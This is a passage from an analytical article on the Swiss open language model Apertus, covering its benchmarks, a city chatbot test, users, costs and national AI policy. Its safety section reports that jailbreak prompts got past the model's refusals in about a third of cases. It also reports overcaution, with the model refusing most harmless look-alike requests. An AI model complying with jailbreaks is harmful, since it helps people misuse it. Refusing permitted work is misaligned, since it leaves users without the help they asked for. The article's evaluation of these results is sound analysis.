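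Translation into several larger languages got worse at the same time. Between versions 1.0 and 1.5, the 8B model's ChrF score for translation from English fell from 60.2 to 47.5 for Filipino, from 46.5 to 40.0 for Urdu and from 46.0 to 40.8 for Tamil. For Serbian in Cyrillic script, it fell from 54.9 to 8.2. A score that low suggests that the model now usually writes Serbian in the Latin alphabet, which would be easier to fix than if it could no longer write Serbian well. Xu and colleagues publish these scores but do not discuss them.

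They conclude from a very hard translation test that the new 8B is better suited to translation than the new 70B. The 8B succeeded on 12 of the 911 texts (1.32%) and the 70B on 6 (0.66%), which is too few successes to support that conclusion.

Apertus can translate well into a small language and still fail to converse in it. Winkler tried the 70B version 1.0 in several small languages for *Apertus tested*, a review on the German technology site heise. The model translated a paragraph about a publishing house into Romansh well, but when asked "Co haveis vus num?" (Romansh for "What is your name?"), it replied in English that it did not understand. It answered one message in Friulian, a related language of north-eastern Italy, and in Ladin it fell into repeating the same sentences. It also stated incorrectly that "strawberry" contains two e's.

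Winkler shows only one or two prompts per language, too few to tell how often such failures occur. But the contrast in Romansh fits the training examples, which taught vocabulary and translation more than conversation. Version 1.5 added more translations. SwitzerlandQA includes questions in Romansh, but Xu and colleagues give one score for all five languages, and their other Romansh tests measure only translation, so it is unclear whether the newer model would understand the question.

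### Tests with real users

Xu and colleagues say that version 1.0's text broke down in long conversations, especially when people switched languages. Most user reports about that version concerned this problem, which the team's benchmarks had not measured. The team has since added an automatic check for repetition. Version 1.5 has a new fault in that its responses sometimes wrongly name a company as its developer, particularly in less common languages.

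The most detailed outside test comes from the Swiss web agency Liip (2026), whose chatbot answers questions about the city of Zurich. The chatbot searches the city's website and passes the relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. Liip runs one version on Apertus and another on a commercial model, and in July 2026 it upgraded the first to Apertus 1.5 and the second to GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in an OpenAI family released that month. Liip's software grades every answer from 1 to 6 and also measures faithfulness, or how closely the answer sticks to the passages supplied.

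| Answers to real users | Number of answers | Average grade | Graded above 3 | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 1,466 | 3.73 | 40.2% | 0.53 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 287 | 3.99 | 59.2% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 216 | 4.81 | 86.6% | 0.84 |

Because the two systems had different users, who asked different questions, Liip also put the same 25 real questions to both. The grades were much closer, at 4.92 for Apertus and 5.08 for Luna, but faithfulness was again 0.59 for Apertus and 0.83 for Luna.

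A third comparison used 20 fixed questions from an earlier test. Apertus improved from 4.40 to 4.70, and Luna scored 5.15. Liip concludes that answer quality is now equivalent on most questions, and 12 of the 20 ended in a tie. However, five of the questions were about the chatbot itself, such as "can you speak english?". On the other 15, which were about the city, Apertus fell from 4.67 to 4.53 and Luna scored 5.40, so all of the improvement on this test came from questions about the chatbot. Fifteen questions are too few to show that Apertus got worse, and the much larger sample of user traffic suggests it improved, but the results on these 15 give little support to the claim that the two models are nearly equal.

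Some of this is due to the chatbot's setup rather than the language model. The Apertus version used different search software, and Liip gave it half as much retrieved text because Apertus cost about four times as much per token. When asked who the mayor was, the chatbot answered that the documents did not name the current one. Liip blames the search, which had failed to find the right page. Apertus got full marks when asked the age of the city in German but 2 out of 6 for the same question in English, probably because the search software was poor at matching English questions with German pages. Two people from the Apertus side reviewed a draft of Liip's article.

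Faithfulness is harder to blame on the search, since it measures how the model uses the passages it receives. The team's own tests also point to a weakness in the model. Without search, the 70B version 1.5 answered 59.6% of short factual questions wrongly and 23.3% correctly. Version 1.0 did slightly better, with 54.0% wrong and 27.4% correct. The new models are much better at recognising questions about things that do not exist. The 8B declined to answer 87.1% of questions about invented entities, up from 27.0%.

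The developers present Apertus as a foundation for other people's products, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues advise using it only after "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing". By that standard, reviewers who judge it as a finished chatbot expect too much. But companies can also download and adapt Gemma 4 or Qwen3.5, which score higher. The case for building on Apertus is strongest for users who need Romansh or need to know what the model was trained on.

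### Safety and bias

The BBQ and HarmBench benchmarks give an outline of Apertus's performance. BBQ uses questions about people from different social groups, often without enough information to answer, to test whether the model falls back on stereotypes, and higher scores are better. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, so lower scores are better. Xu and colleagues combined direct requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts people have written to get around a model's refusals.

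| In percent | Apertus 1.0 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 65.2 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 80.5 | 73.2 | 75.3 | 72.0 |
| HarmBench | 35.2 | 26.5 | 31.9 | 29.1 | 21.0 | 1.6 | 39.2 |

The 8B version 1.5 complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests but 31.5% of jailbreaks. Its refusals protect against casual misuse, but not against anyone who looks up a known jailbreak. Qwen3.5, a model of similar size, resisted nearly all of these prompts.

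The team regards refusals as a weak defence for any model with downloadable weights, because further training can remove them. Before the release, it therefore removed the refusals itself and worked with outside evaluators to examine what the models could contribute to serious harm, such as weapons development. Xu and colleagues say that the main protection against malicious use is the models' limited capability. This is a reasonable way to judge the release of weights, but it does little for an organisation that offers Apertus to the public, which has to provide its own protection against jailbreaks. The argument will also weaken as later versions become more capable.

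The new safety training has made the models overcautious. OR-Bench contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On its hardest part, the 8B's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after supervised finetuning to 81.5% in the released model, and the 70B's from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of these prompts deserve a refusal, so the rate of mistaken refusals is lower than these figures. According to Liip, the Apertus team said that these results matched the chatbot's new tendency to decline to answer.

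The 70B's BBQ score is the best in the comparison, but the team used BBQ to guide its preference training, so the score may overstate how well the model avoids stereotypes elsewhere. BBQ is in English, and Xu and colleagues report no equivalent test for German, French or any of Apertus's other languages. They did test for toxic text in several languages, and the rate rose in the new version from 4.7% to 7.9% for the 8B and from 3.7% to 7.0% for the 70B.

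## Who uses Apertus, and should states build such models?

By September 2026, a year after the launch, users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. In late October, Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants* put the figure at six million and reported that Apertus had overtaken the French company Mistral. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company's servers may fetch the same model hundreds of times while another company downloads it once and serves thousands of people. The comparison with Mistral also depends on which of Mistral's many models one counts.

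Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community lead, gave more useful numbers in Ibrahim's anniversary article for Swissinfo. He knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derived models, which others made by modifying Apertus. Both figures are minimums, since users of an openly licensed model don't have to report what they do with it. But a deployment can be anything from a brief trial to a service for a whole administration, and a derived model may have no users. Lavrovsky acknowledges that it is still unclear how much practical value the interest has produced.

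### Translation in Ticino

The best-documented user is the canton of Ticino, one of two Swiss cantons where Italian is an official language. Its staff translate between Italian, German and French, as well as Spanish, Romanian and Ukrainian, and many of the documents contain private information. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* explains that employees may use online services such as DeepL, but must first remove personal details by hand where necessary. Some confidential data has to stay inside the canton's data centre, so the canton installed GPUs there to run a translation tool locally. The migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages, benefits most.

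Artificialy, a Ticino company, adapted the 8B version 1.0 for the task. It trained the model on translation data in several stages, selecting the data more carefully at each stage, and finished with human translations and human feedback. In the company's own tests, the original 8B scored 90%, the 70B 92% and Meta's open-weight Llama Scout 91.4%. The adapted 8B scored 94%.

EPFL does not explain what these percentages measure, and Artificialy sells the product. The comparison with Llama also seems uneven, because only Apertus appears to have had the extra training. The scores still suggest that a small model can match much larger ones on a narrow task after some tuning. They predate the trial with about 100 employees, which EPFL announced in March 2026, so they don't show how many errors remain in real official documents.

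Privacy alone does not explain the choice of Apertus. Artificialy's tool previously used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral that the canton could also have run in its data centre. Rudi Belotti, who heads systems and user support at the canton's computing centre, gives full openness as an important reason for the switch. He also believes that Apertus learned only from data that was free of copyright and released for AI training. This is wrong, because much of the web text that passed the opt-out filter is presumably under copyright. The team published its data rules, so anyone who reads them can discover the mistake.

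### Other users and hosts

Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, runs Apertus locally to prepare political news for its daily newsletter. According to CSCS, its journalists also use an Apertus-based tool to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts and compare what politicians said with what they later did. EPFL researchers used Apertus as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building medical language models.

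The most prominent foreign user is AI Singapore, a government programme that builds the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. Its representative Leslie Teo told Swissinfo that researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data a model was trained on, which few models allow. Apertus is only one of the models that SEA-LION builds on. According to Sanders and Schneier (2026) in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, the programme first trained small models from scratch and later mainly adapted open-weight models from Google and Alibaba.

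Organisations without suitable machines can use Apertus through a hosting service. Swisscom offers it on its Swiss AI platform, and CSCS opened a service for Swiss academics in July 2026. Public AI offers it to everyone and, as of February 2026, did so for free, using computing power donated by CSCS, Amazon's cloud division, the cloud company Cudo and public programmes in Australia, Germany and Singapore. Choosing a Swiss model therefore does not guarantee that the data stays in Switzerland.

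In September 2026 the Swiss privacy company Proton agreed to pass on feedback about Apertus 1.5 volunteered by users of its assistant Lumo. Chats stay private and encrypted, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). Schlag calls such feedback the one thing that open models have lacked. The first version supports his view, since its failures in long conversations came to light through users.

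### Organisations that chose other models

Liip, the agency behind the Zurich chatbot, has not used Apertus in any client project. Josef Kruckenberg, who heads its generative AI projects, told Swissinfo that the first version was not ready and that it was too early to settle on concrete uses for version 1.5.

The federal parliament's new AI assistant, PIA, does not offer Apertus. Fichter (2026) reports in *Welche Sprachmodelle stecken hinter der neuen "KI" für das Bundesparlament?* that members had been uploading confidential committee papers to ChatGPT and Claude. In September 2026, parliament's administration approved a pilot of PIA for about a year, at a cost of up to 150,000 francs. Swisscom runs the assistant and stores the data in Switzerland. Users can choose between models from Alibaba, Google and Mistral, but not Apertus, even though Swisscom is the strategic partner of the Swiss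 AI Initiative. The parliamentary services told Fichter which models they offer, but the reason for leaving out Apertus is not public. An obvious possibility is that Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma score higher.

Swisscom also chose a foreign model for its consumer assistant, myAI. When myAI launched in September 2025, the same month as Apertus, it used Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, according to Swisscom (2025). The federal administration's internal Gov-GPT used Meta's Llama in March 2025, as C4DT's *Bundesrat experimentiert mit eigener KI* (2025) noted critically, but Apertus did not exist yet.

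### What Apertus cost

Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that the final training run took 6 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip working for one hour) and the whole project perhaps 10 million. At commercial prices of 6 to 10 dollars an hour, they put the computing cost at 36 to 100 million dollars. About 20 researchers worked mainly on the model for six months, and about 80 other people contributed.

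Switzerland already owned the Alps supercomputer, so it did not pay commercial prices to train Apertus. Swissinfo's *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty* puts the cost of Alps at about 100 million francs, with another 20 million through 2028 for the Swiss AI Initiative and about 10 million a year for management and energy. The ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities, helps fund the initiative. The electricity for training Apertus cost more than a million francs, according to *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW).

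By a rough estimate from these figures, the computing cost the public about 3 million francs, excluding salaries. Alps has nearly 11,000 of the relevant chips, which could supply about 94 million GPU hours a year if they ran continuously. Apertus used about 11% of that. If Alps lasts five years, it costs about 30 million francs a year, including running costs. The journalist François Pilet, who mocked the first version's factual errors, complained in SwissCommunity that the universities had spent ten million francs on a "modern art performance". His figure is closer to this estimate than to the commercial price.

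Budgets also leave out the computing time that other scientists lose while a language model is training. At its peak, Apertus occupied 4,096 chips, or 38% of the total. Lavrovsky acknowledges a debate about how CSCS allocates its resources, although Ibrahim's article names no critics. Apertus's average share of 11% over a year looks modest for a national flagship project, but using 38% for weeks at a time could well delay other work.

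### The positions of government and parliament

The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, has not made a national language model part of its main policy on digital sovereignty. In November 2025 it defined digital sovereignty as the state's ability to monitor and act in the digital space so that it can fulfil its tasks. The measures it lists include open-source software, the use of several cloud providers and the electronic identity card, but not Apertus (Federal Council, 2025). It also told member of parliament Sophie Michaud Gigon that it planned no economic measures to support Swiss digital companies.

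A Federal Chancellery spokesperson told Swissinfo that month that sovereign technology needs continuous spending on equipment and staff, which raises doubts about its long-term future. The spokesperson also said that open models such as Apertus provide no extra stability because a worldwide community of volunteers maintains them. This misdescribes Apertus, whose core team works at two federal universities and a national computing centre. The concern about money is more justified, since the 20 million francs run only to 2028.

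Parliament wants the state to do more to support sovereign digital infrastructure. In March 2026 the Council of States, the upper chamber, voted 31 to 11 for a motion by Charles Juillard on the subject, and the National Council followed in September by 126 to 66. Netzwoche's *Nationalrat will eine souveräne Schweizer KI-Infrastruktur* (2026) reports that the Federal Council had opposed the motion. The text, which datenrecht.ch reproduces, requires a change in the law so that the federal government can promote and co-finance such infrastructure, including a cloud service, but it does not call for a language model.

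Opponents of the motion consider the existing laws sufficient and fear high costs. The industry association Swico points out in its *Sessionsempfehlungen Herbstsession 2026* (2026) that the government is already building its own cloud. The business federation economiesuisse (2026) supports domestic infrastructure for core state functions, but elsewhere prefers a range of suppliers, open standards and international cooperation.

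None of these decisions gives elected politicians a say over Apertus. Sanders and Schneier, who strongly support publicly built AI, note that the researchers deliberately keep the project independent of political institutions. This independence protects it from interference, but citizens have less influence over Apertus than they do over a public water or electricity company.

### Running a model and making one

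Sovereign AI is AI that a state or its institutions can run, inspect and change without depending on a foreign supplier. The term covers two kinds of control. An organisation controls how a model runs if it has the weights on its own machines, where no supplier can read the data or switch the model off. Any suitable open-weight model allows this. A country controls how models are made if it can decide what they learn and train a new one when it needs to, which requires a project like Apertus.

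This weakens the best-known argument for a public model, which is that it protects sensitive data. Data protection is a good reason for Ticino not to send residents' files to a foreign service, but PIA offers similar protection with Chinese, American and French models.

Bosselut makes a related argument about dependence. He told Swissinfo that the companies behind ChatGPT or Claude could cut off Switzerland overnight or send its data to the US government, and that the same applies to Chinese models. This is true of online services, but Alibaba cannot switch off a copy of Qwen on Swisscom's servers. It can stop publishing new versions, or publish them on worse terms, and the Swiss copy would slowly go out of date. A national team protects against this, provided it stays good enough to build a useful replacement.

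### Openness, languages and skills

Full openness lets outsiders inspect how a model was made, which open weights alone do not allow. Samuel Hufschmid, an editor at Bajour, told CSCS, "With Apertus, we know what we're building on." One counterargument is that most customers never examine training data and can judge a model by its answers. They can easily discover, for example, that the Chinese model DeepSeek refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Subtler slants are harder to find that way, and test questions cannot show whether a developer respected website opt-outs. Full openness is therefore most valuable to researchers and to public bodies that must justify where a model came from.

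One argument for building national models is that commercial developers have little reason to serve small languages. David Shrier of Imperial College London also sees national models as a counterweight to the "cultural monopoly" of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Apertus's lead in Romansh supports the first argument. But the large improvement in version 1.5 came with only 30,000 added translation examples, and someone could train Gemma or Qwen on similar material. SEA-LION already adapts foreign models in this way. The Romansh data may therefore be a more lasting public investment than any one model trained on it.

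Building a model also trains people. Aldo Podestà, co-founder of the Swiss AI company Giotto, compares control of AI to control of electricity and argues that a country without the expertise would fall behind. economiesuisse also wants deep technical knowledge, but as an alternative to isolation, and Swiss engineers can learn a lot, though not everything, by adapting foreign models. The Apertus team discovered its poor choice of learning rate and its missing datasets only by doing large training runs. Keeping people with this experience can be difficult because, as Schlag told Sanders and Schneier, maintaining a public model involves much work that does not help an academic career.

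### Performance and the cost of keeping up

Critics of the project can point first to performance. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, which sells Apertus-based tools, estimates that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Schlag, from the Apertus team, told CSCS that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" but about trustworthy and transparent AI that organisations can build on. Ticino's translation tool shows that some useful tasks do not need a frontier model.

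That reply does not answer the stronger objection that Switzerland can run better foreign open-weight models on its own machines for free. Parliament has done so with PIA. For an office that mainly needs summaries or drafts and has no special interest in the training data, a foreign model seems the better choice today. The case for Apertus then depends on its openness, the languages it handles unusually well and its value as insurance.

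A state that wants a model like Apertus as insurance has to keep investing in it. Alexander Ilic, head of ETH's AI Center, expects Switzerland to need 20 to 100 times more computing power within ten years. Marcel Salathé, co-director of EPFL's AI centre, says sovereignty would require much larger investments, but that the government is cutting research budgets. Singapore has set aside about 1.3 billion francs for AI projects, though its SEA-LION language model is only one of them.

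The team can keep costs down by continuing to train an existing model, as it did for version 1.5, but that approach carried over some of the old model's weaknesses. Countries could also share the cost. Shrier and his colleague Aldo Faisal propose a federation of national AI systems, and Joshua Tan of Public AI promotes an "Airbus for AI", after the European aircraft maker. Tan doubts that most countries have the capacity or interest to build a large model alone. A shared model would be cheaper for each country, but each would have less say over it, and governments would have to persuade taxpayers to fund something that also benefits foreigners.

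### How independent Apertus is

Apertus itself depends on foreign technology. The team trained it on chips from the American company Nvidia, adapted a French tokenizer and used American and Chinese models in post-training. These dependencies don't all matter equally. The team has its own copy of the tokenizer, which nobody can take back. Another model could replace Qwen as the judge of Apertus's answers, although it might apply the Charter differently.

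Chips are the serious constraint, because Switzerland needs them to run models and to train new ones. SATW considers the country fortunate to have bought its Nvidia chips before the United States restricted exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration narrowed the list of countries with free access to the most advanced chips, which hurt Swiss research. The Trump administration dropped that rule a few months later, but a future administration could introduce another. Alps would keep working then, so Switzerland could still run Apertus and train models of a similar size, but it could not easily obtain the computing power that Ilic expects it to need.

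Salathé says control over every level of the supply chain is "completely impossible for a small country like Switzerland". Apertus gives Switzerland full control over running a moderately capable model and partial control over building its successor.
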